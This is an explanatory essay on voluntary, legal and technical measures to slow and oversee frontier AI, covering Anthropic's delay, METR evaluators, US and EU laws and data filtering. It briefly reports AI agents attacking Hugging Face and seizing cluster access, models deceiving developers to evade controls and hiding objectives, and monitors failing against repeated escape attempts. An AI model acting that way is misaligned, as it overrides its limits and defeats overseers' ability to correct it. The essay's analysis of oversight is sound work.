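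Amodei also described changes besides the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. It had also set up tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. If this work succeeds, it may reduce the risk more than the six-week delay does, because it would also protect later models. For now, the evidence that it has succeeded comes from Anthropic.

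It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. An earlier decision probably hurt the company more. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. How well such a restriction protects people also depends on the company's security, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

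### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's other promise, the 14-day wait, is more specific because it states how long the wait lasts and which work it covers. Safety research is exempt, so the promise's effect depends largely on where the company draws the line between safety and capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check the waiting period or record which jobs used the new model.

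The rule would probably slow Anthropic only slightly, even with perfect compliance. Suppose the company finishes an important model every six weeks or so, roughly the pace METR's dates suggest. Its capabilities researchers would then have to use the previous model, which is only one step behind, for two weeks in every six. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step. It may be more useful as a trial of whether a company can separate the two kinds of research, because any legal speed limit would need the same distinction.

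### Embedded evaluators

If outsiders can't verify a pause, an obvious remedy is to give some of them access to AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had started work there. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

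The rules on what outside evaluators can publish matter at least as much as their access to models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026, companies provided their most capable internal models but decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI later sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic finally accepted, it can't veto METR's findings. It can remove details in a few narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut was unjustified.

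Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

Security specialists disagreed about how much six people can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access the best news he had seen all week and hoped other companies would copy it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but wrote that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get teams of examiners with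 decades of established practice. He thinks METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, asks who selects the evaluators. Anthropic answers that they must own no part of the company and not depend on it for money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which makes it easier for METR to disagree with any one developer.

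Outside access has helped developers find security weaknesses. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR carried out with the safety organisation Redwood Research and published in October, also revealed new weaknesses. Developers can repair weaknesses they know about, and these findings are some of the best-documented benefits of any voluntary measure. They don't show how many weaknesses remain. Evaluators can also be a risk, since a thief might go through them to reach a company's secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own earlier in the year, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

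### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Staff monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, and make sure that the models don't hack into other systems.
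- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The 2026 accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it tells companies to create particular bodies with specified jobs. It also covers models still in training, when several of the 2026 incidents took place. But the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes doesn't name any result that would oblige a company to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards.

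The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so the public could be in much the same position as Wang and colleagues, who searched company websites for signs that companies had kept their promises. Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, and their average score in that study was 71%. A company could satisfy the Accord by hiring a lenient auditor or by giving a demanding one full access, and outsiders might struggle to tell which it had done.

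The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Nothing published by December shows whether the Accord has changed what any signatory does. More than two weeks before it signed, Anthropic had already promised to take in evaluators.

### The race to the top

Amodei answers much of this criticism by arguing that one company's promises also change how the others behave, which he calls a "race to the top". Other developers can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports about risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Companies also compete for staff, and when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.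 He says he has seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

Some of the record fits Amodei's account. Safety frameworks spread to at least eight companies in about 17 months, and outside evaluation went from a promise by Anthropic to a commitment by six companies in 17 days. But there were other causes. Governments had asked for the frameworks at Seoul, and the White House was dealing with the aftermath of several hacking incidents. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence that rivals became interested, but he doesn't claim it measures how much safer they became. If companies copy one another, they can also copy a retreat, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

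Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but thinks it has a serious drawback. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that a company in second place can still get others to improve on safety, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push so hard for first place.

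*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira went further, arguing that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build advanced AI. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, defended Anthropic as well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

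Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit the company. Ramos suspects that Amodei's proposals are meant to prevent stricter rules. Tech Trenches finds that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to its product launches and fundraising, though the writer admits that he can't prove anyone planned it. When a company releases models every few weeks, almost any essay will appear near a launch.

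Albergotti, a technology journalist, thinks that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. But the effect of a company's promises matters more than its sincerity, because keeping a promise can reduce the risk even if the company profits from it, and a sincere promise can achieve nothing. Critics have a stronger argument when they ask Anthropic to do alone what it wants the law to require. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recorded this complaint in July, when staff of several companies, including Amodei, signed the letter asking for government help with pacing AI development.

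One of StanislavKrym's readers answered that stopping alone is a bad choice, even for someone very worried, if the rivals who carry on are more likely to cause a disaster. This explains how Amodei can want a general slowdown without stopping first. But the argument depends on his company being more careful than its rivals, which every company in a race has a reason to believe about itself.

OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other frontier company to make the same commitment. Keeping that commitment would be a much bigger step than a six-week delay. But Tech Trenches notes that they gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Without these, a company could believe it was keeping the promise until it lost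 control.

### Has AI development slowed down?

The best outside evidence about the pace of AI development comes from a separate METR project that began before the embedded evaluators arrived. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but is very unsure of that number.

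Midway through this investigation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and at least one of the three unreleased models finished training afterward. The six-week delay started later, so the finding isn't a fair test of it. METR estimated the trend over a whole year, so the finding also can't show what happened in the few weeks after his September essay. But it does show how much a voluntary slowdown would have to overcome. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. If the company had made no progress at all for six weeks of that year, it would still have advanced about as much as it used to in 20 months.

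METR's report also shows what outside scrutiny can miss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers must trust its judgement more than they should have to. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argues that the missing details would have shown other developers how to go faster and so increased the risks that worry METR. He may be right, in which case some of the evidence outsiders most need to judge a company's restraint would be dangerous to publish, and someone with legal access to the unredacted version would have to do the judging.

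## What can national and state laws achieve without a treaty?

Unlike a pledge, a law binds a company even when compliance becomes inconvenient. Governments can also demand documents that a company would never publish. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

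By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models. The American laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing, while the European law also lets officials take a model off the market.

### The laws so far

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many uses of AI, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

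| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Above the threshold: test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
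| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
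| Can anyone stop a training run? | No direct power | No | No |
| Can anyone stop a release? | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the final version is weaker and resembles California's law.

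Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes it and the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He explains that a few years ago nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later, and by June 2026 he thought it was time to write them.

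The US government has relied on companies to cooperate. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for review of new models before release, but companies can legally refuse it. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for mandatory testing.

These laws all miss models that MIRI's treaty would forbid. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is too small for SB 53 and RAISE and falls below the threshold for the EU's stricter duties (though the Commission can designate a smaller model if it seems dangerous enough). The gap will probably widen. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 in about two years. The revenue test in the American laws also means that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very large model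 and escape most of the duties.

### What each kind of rule does to the risk

Disclosure can help before anything goes wrong. A published framework lets outsiders look for weak points, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that breaks a promise can be fined. But the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. For such a change, the law requires a company only to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

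Incident reports come after a failure, but they may prevent a worse one if other companies and regulators learn from them. Whether a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the law did not require a report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, sees the same difficulty in a proposed federal framework. It points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

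Employees often know about a danger before anyone else. SB 53 forbids companies to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The law's protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on general employment law.

Audits test whether a company's claims are true. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The institute's Nat Purser says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. An audit that finds a dangerous fault before release lowers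 the risk only if someone has to fix the fault.

Companies pay damages only after harm occurs, though the prospect of a lawsuit can make them more careful beforehand. This deterrent is weak for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the world is $1 trillion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $10 billion, a hundredth as much. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that neither is enough alone.

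California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage to property. This gives companies a reason to submit to inspection voluntarily, but it also weakens their incentive to do more than the certifier requires. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes instead to hold a company responsible for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had complied with every AI regulation.

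The power to block a model is the most direct of these tools because it can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it. In the EU, however, this power concerns whether a model can be on the market, so it does little about a model that a company is still training or keeps for its own use.

### Enforcement so far

These laws are too new to have much of a record. California's attorney general has been able to bring cases under SB 53 only since January 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's law has not yet taken effect.

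A $1 million fine under SB 53 is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, so the law probably has to rely on embarrassment and the threat of further legislation. The maximum European fine is much more serious, since a company with annual sales of $20 billion could owe $600 million. Losing access to the European market could cost it more.

In October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), senior Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools doing things their designers did not intend. Democrats were in the minority and could not compel testimony, but they will be able to from January.

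### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 would bind only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account of its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
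2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host evaluators like those now working at Anthropic.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helped to improve later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
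5. **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of capability, and could block the training or use of models that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The second principle is a big change from what Amodei proposed in June, when he compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or deter their deployment. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials and need stricter rules. Five months later, he wanted the government to be able to stop training as well. Of the measures short of a ban, this is the closest to the "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build, although it would work in only one country.

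The speed limit would matter most if AI systems became able to build their successors quickly. If each generation took 30 days to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and cut the number of generations from twelve a year to about three. If each generation took six months, the same wait would cut the number only from two a year to about 1.3. These are the largest slowdowns the rule could achieve, because a company's researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

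A company might also avoid the wait by upgrading a model in many small steps, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each version with the last one that had completed its wait. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI raises a more basic objection, that the proposed waiting periods are "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. The agency's power to extend the wait partly addresses this objection, if the agency is willing to use it, because repeated extensions could keep new models out of the self-improvement loop indefinitely.

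The fifth principle avoids a weakness of limits on computing power, because a threshold based on what a model can do would still apply after training needed less of it. But it is hard to choose that threshold and to decide how safe a model must be to pass it. Amodei proposes no values for either, so the principle could mean anything from a formality to something close to a halt.

Sanders and Casar's bill would leave much less to an agency. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

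### OpenAI's evolving limit

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, though they start from a different worry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that AI should keep people in control, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far enough beyond what people can understand.

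The limit would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct word. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

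Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that changes smoothly as models improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. And language models already predict text better than people, so the score doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people at anything else.

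OpenAI's proposal lacks a first threshold and a means of enforcement, and it also names nobody to check compliance, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no particular role. OpenAI argues that a cautious company needs shared standards because it can't otherwise tell whether its rivals are being equally cautious. This describes the problem well, but an agreement that nobody checks wouldn't solve it. Amodei's proposal is stronger on checking compliance, and he has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, so a law could combine the two proposals.

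### Who would write the rules?

When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. His answer is to exempt smaller companies. This would protect a start-up until it reached the frontier, where it would face tests and evaluators that its established rivals already had the staff to handle. These requirements could reduce competition, but complying with them would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

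Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more worried that the rules for companies will be too weak. He says the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. It would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock says people at Anthropic now call their support for it a mistake, an explanation he doesn't find plausible. As a test, he suggests that somebody write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

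Bullock's evidence is about what the company did, so it deserves more weight than general suspicion about motives. It is also a reason to judge each bill by its text, because a law with independent testing and a real power to block would restrain Anthropic whatever its chief executive hoped to gain.

### Do regulators know enough?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated industries. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The US government starts from a weak position. Wiblin suspects that China, by stealing model weights, has more access to American frontier models than the US government does.

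A framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before a model's release. But the centre couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute found that the requirement could easily become meaningless if the centre lacked the staff to keep up with every new model.

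Amodei suggests that the government could license private organisations to do the testing, then inspect their work. These organisations could pay enough to attract specialists, which a government department might struggle to do. However, a company that chooses its own tester has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the government would need enough expertise to notice the leniency.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail even with enough staff, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do. The result could be "safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval.

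How serious this objection is depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, a model whose risks are unknown can be released, whereas it would be delayed if the company had to show that it was safe. Amodei's second principle would let the government act against models that "present an unacceptable risk", which sounds like it puts the burden on the regulator. His fifth, which asks for matching improvements in safety, comes closer to putting it on the company. Lawmakers could answer much of Westover and Sheffield's objection by writing that burden clearly into the law, though companies would fight it.

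### Models that never go on sale

Rules about releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and an AI system that no customer ever uses could still build its successor. This is why it matters that Amodei extends the blocking power to training and internal use.

SB 53 makes a small start by requiring large developers to send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Three months is a long time at the present pace of AI development, and officials can't order a company to change anything. But the summaries at least let people outside the company learn that the risk exists.

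A government with power over internal use also needs a way to detect when a company breaks the rules. It can see when a model goes on sale, but not which models a company's researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could see this, and staff could report violations if the law protected them. The speed limit therefore depends on the third principle, and a bill that kept the limit but dropped the evaluators would be little better than the voluntary version.

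### Developers abroad

National laws can reach some foreign companies. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in Europe, so American companies have to comply or give up their European customers. The US could set similar conditions, but they would not cover foreign military projects or foreign companies that stayed out of the American market.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with chip export controls, better protection for model weights and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a national law could have effects beyond its jurisdiction. The effect on China would weaken as Chinese companies relied more on their own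 research.

Kokotajlo now prefers to begin with domestic regulation, and supporters of a halt have a reason to want it too. A government that had already learned to monitor its own companies would have more to offer in treaty negotiations and could prove that it was complying with the agreement.

### Congress after the elections

The November elections made American legislation more likely, but the main obstacle is still the need for Republican votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster (a tactic that lets a minority block most bills). Overriding a veto from President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

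Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably attainable, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action on AI. He expects overriding a veto to be much harder. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders is hopeful about Trump himself, because "he changes his mind every day".

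Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, plans one bill to require that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and another to clarify when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

Wiblin describes four things Congress could do despite the threat of a veto:

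- **Pass measures that both parties already like.** Congress could make companies protect their model weights before they train more powerful systems. Protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress might also win enough votes to survive a veto.
- **Use must-pass bills.** The president can't easily veto the bills that fund the government and the military, so negotiators often add other measures to them. Wiblin would use one to fund the government's AI testing centre properly.
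- **Question nominees.** The Senate confirms senior officials and could reject people whose views on AI differ sharply from its own.
- **Hold hearings.** Committees could make company staff say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power these use, and whether any safety tests had results too embarrassing to publish.

The annual defence bill shows the promise and limits of the second route. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in it because he wants more military spending. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gives at least a couple of the proposed chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to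 AI chips*, these measures would make chipmakers track advanced chips and give Congress more say over exports. They could make later limits on AI easier to enforce, but none would make an American company test or delay a model.

Hearings are the most likely of the four to happen because they don't need the president's signature. If lawmakers used their powers to see evidence that Anthropic won't publish, hearings might also fill the gap left by METR's redacted report on the company. Democrats haven't agreed on who would lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, failed to unseat Chuck Schumer as leader.

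Wiblin doubts that all this would be enough. He thinks companies need time to study their models while the models are still near human level, and he sees no majority large enough to force a slowdown over a veto. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could produce such a majority.

The president might be able to make companies pace AI development without a new act of Congress. The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require this "with essentially no further preparation". A reader of its blog objected that no existing law allows it and that passing one would take too long. The project may have been thinking more about practicality than legality, and the reader's doubt is a good reason for Congress to grant the authority in advance. While Trump opposes binding rules, the authority matters mainly in case he changes his mind or a later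 president favors them.

### Preemption

US federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. Technology companies want a single national standard so that they don't have to follow different rules in dozens of states. The risk is that Congress overrides the state laws and puts little or nothing in their place.

In 2025, Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without passing any federal rules. Amodei campaigned against the plan, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so those laws stand unless a judge or Congress overturns them.

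Later proposals offer something in return, but under the FRONTIER Act a single unwilling official could leave the country without state or federal enforcement. Amodei now says a federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, but would accept national rules on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and labelling AI-generated content.

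Congress may still be unable to pass a federal law without preempting state laws, since preemption is one of the few things Democrats can offer Republicans and the industry. Narrow preemption would do little harm. For example, Congress could replace fifty different incident-reporting forms with one and leave states free to demand audits or block a release. Broad preemption would stop the states from acting, and they are the part of government most likely to act soon. Democrats won full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress. Wiblin wants California to take big steps immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can act.

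## What can narrow technical steps achieve?

An AI company can guard its model weights and check its models for signs of deception without a new law. Steps like these can protect against misuse and loss of control. Amodei thinks misuse depends mainly on the safeguards developers add to a model, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

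An imperfect safeguard can still reduce misuse. If 100 people tried to build a weapon with an AI's help and a safeguard defeated 70 of them, the world would face 30 attempts instead of 100. Such a safeguard may achieve much less against loss of control, because a misaligned system can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. The value of a monitor therefore depends heavily on how people respond to its alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a system's attempts to escape, and the attempts are independent. If the system can make 500 attempts, its chance of escaping at least once is more than 99%, but if people shut it down at the first alarm, that chance is only 1%.

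### Securing model weights

Companies can encrypt their weights, keep them on isolated computers and limit which employees have access. These measures make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a model and strip out its safeguards, and harder for a model to copy itself to other computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption and stricter isolation among the precautions for GPT-6 Astra.

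Outsiders can rarely test such defences, because a company that described them in detail would help thieves. Some of the best public evidence comes from an accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is a bad sign for weight security whatever the agents were looking for, because human spies might exploit similar weaknesses. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

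Even with perfect security, rivals can distil a model by training on its output, and the copy lacks the original's safeguards. The most valuable output is the hidden reasoning a model generates before answering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. That is a big improvement by the company's own measure, but rivals can still learn from the answers every customer sees.

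Protecting model weights from theft does not help when developers publish the weights. A company can also lose control of a misaligned model while using it, even if the weights are perfectly secure.

### Removing dangerous biology

A model that has never read about dangerous biology should be less useful to someone planning an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering out documents about dangerous biology. The filter flagged documents by keyword, and in some versions a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8–9% of all documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

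The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training could withstand.

Data filtering looks less impressive when measured by the cost of undoing it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would take less than $100 of computing. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but further training restored even the largest one's performance for about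 $80. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill, which would stop some people. They would also need the model's weights, so filtering protects best when a company keeps its weights secure.

Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The experiment also measured knowledge with test questions, not whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. A superintelligence could presumably rediscover whatever its developers had left out.

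Companies that make DNA to order can add another barrier by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used, but it doesn't cover suppliers that refuse to screen or sequences not yet recognised as dangerous.

In both cases, an attacker can look for a less careful supplier. O'Brien and colleagues write that open models lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A company that filters its data may therefore deny attackers a capability only until someone else publishes a similar model without the filter. Screening differs in that a government can require it of every supplier in the country.

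### Training models not to deceive

Developers can also train models to be honest. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit their mistakes on simple tasks. The models then became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even though the training hadn't covered this. The researchers had told the models to keep these objectives secret, but an instruction is probably a weaker motive than a goal picked up in training. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to pursue an objective it can't put into words.

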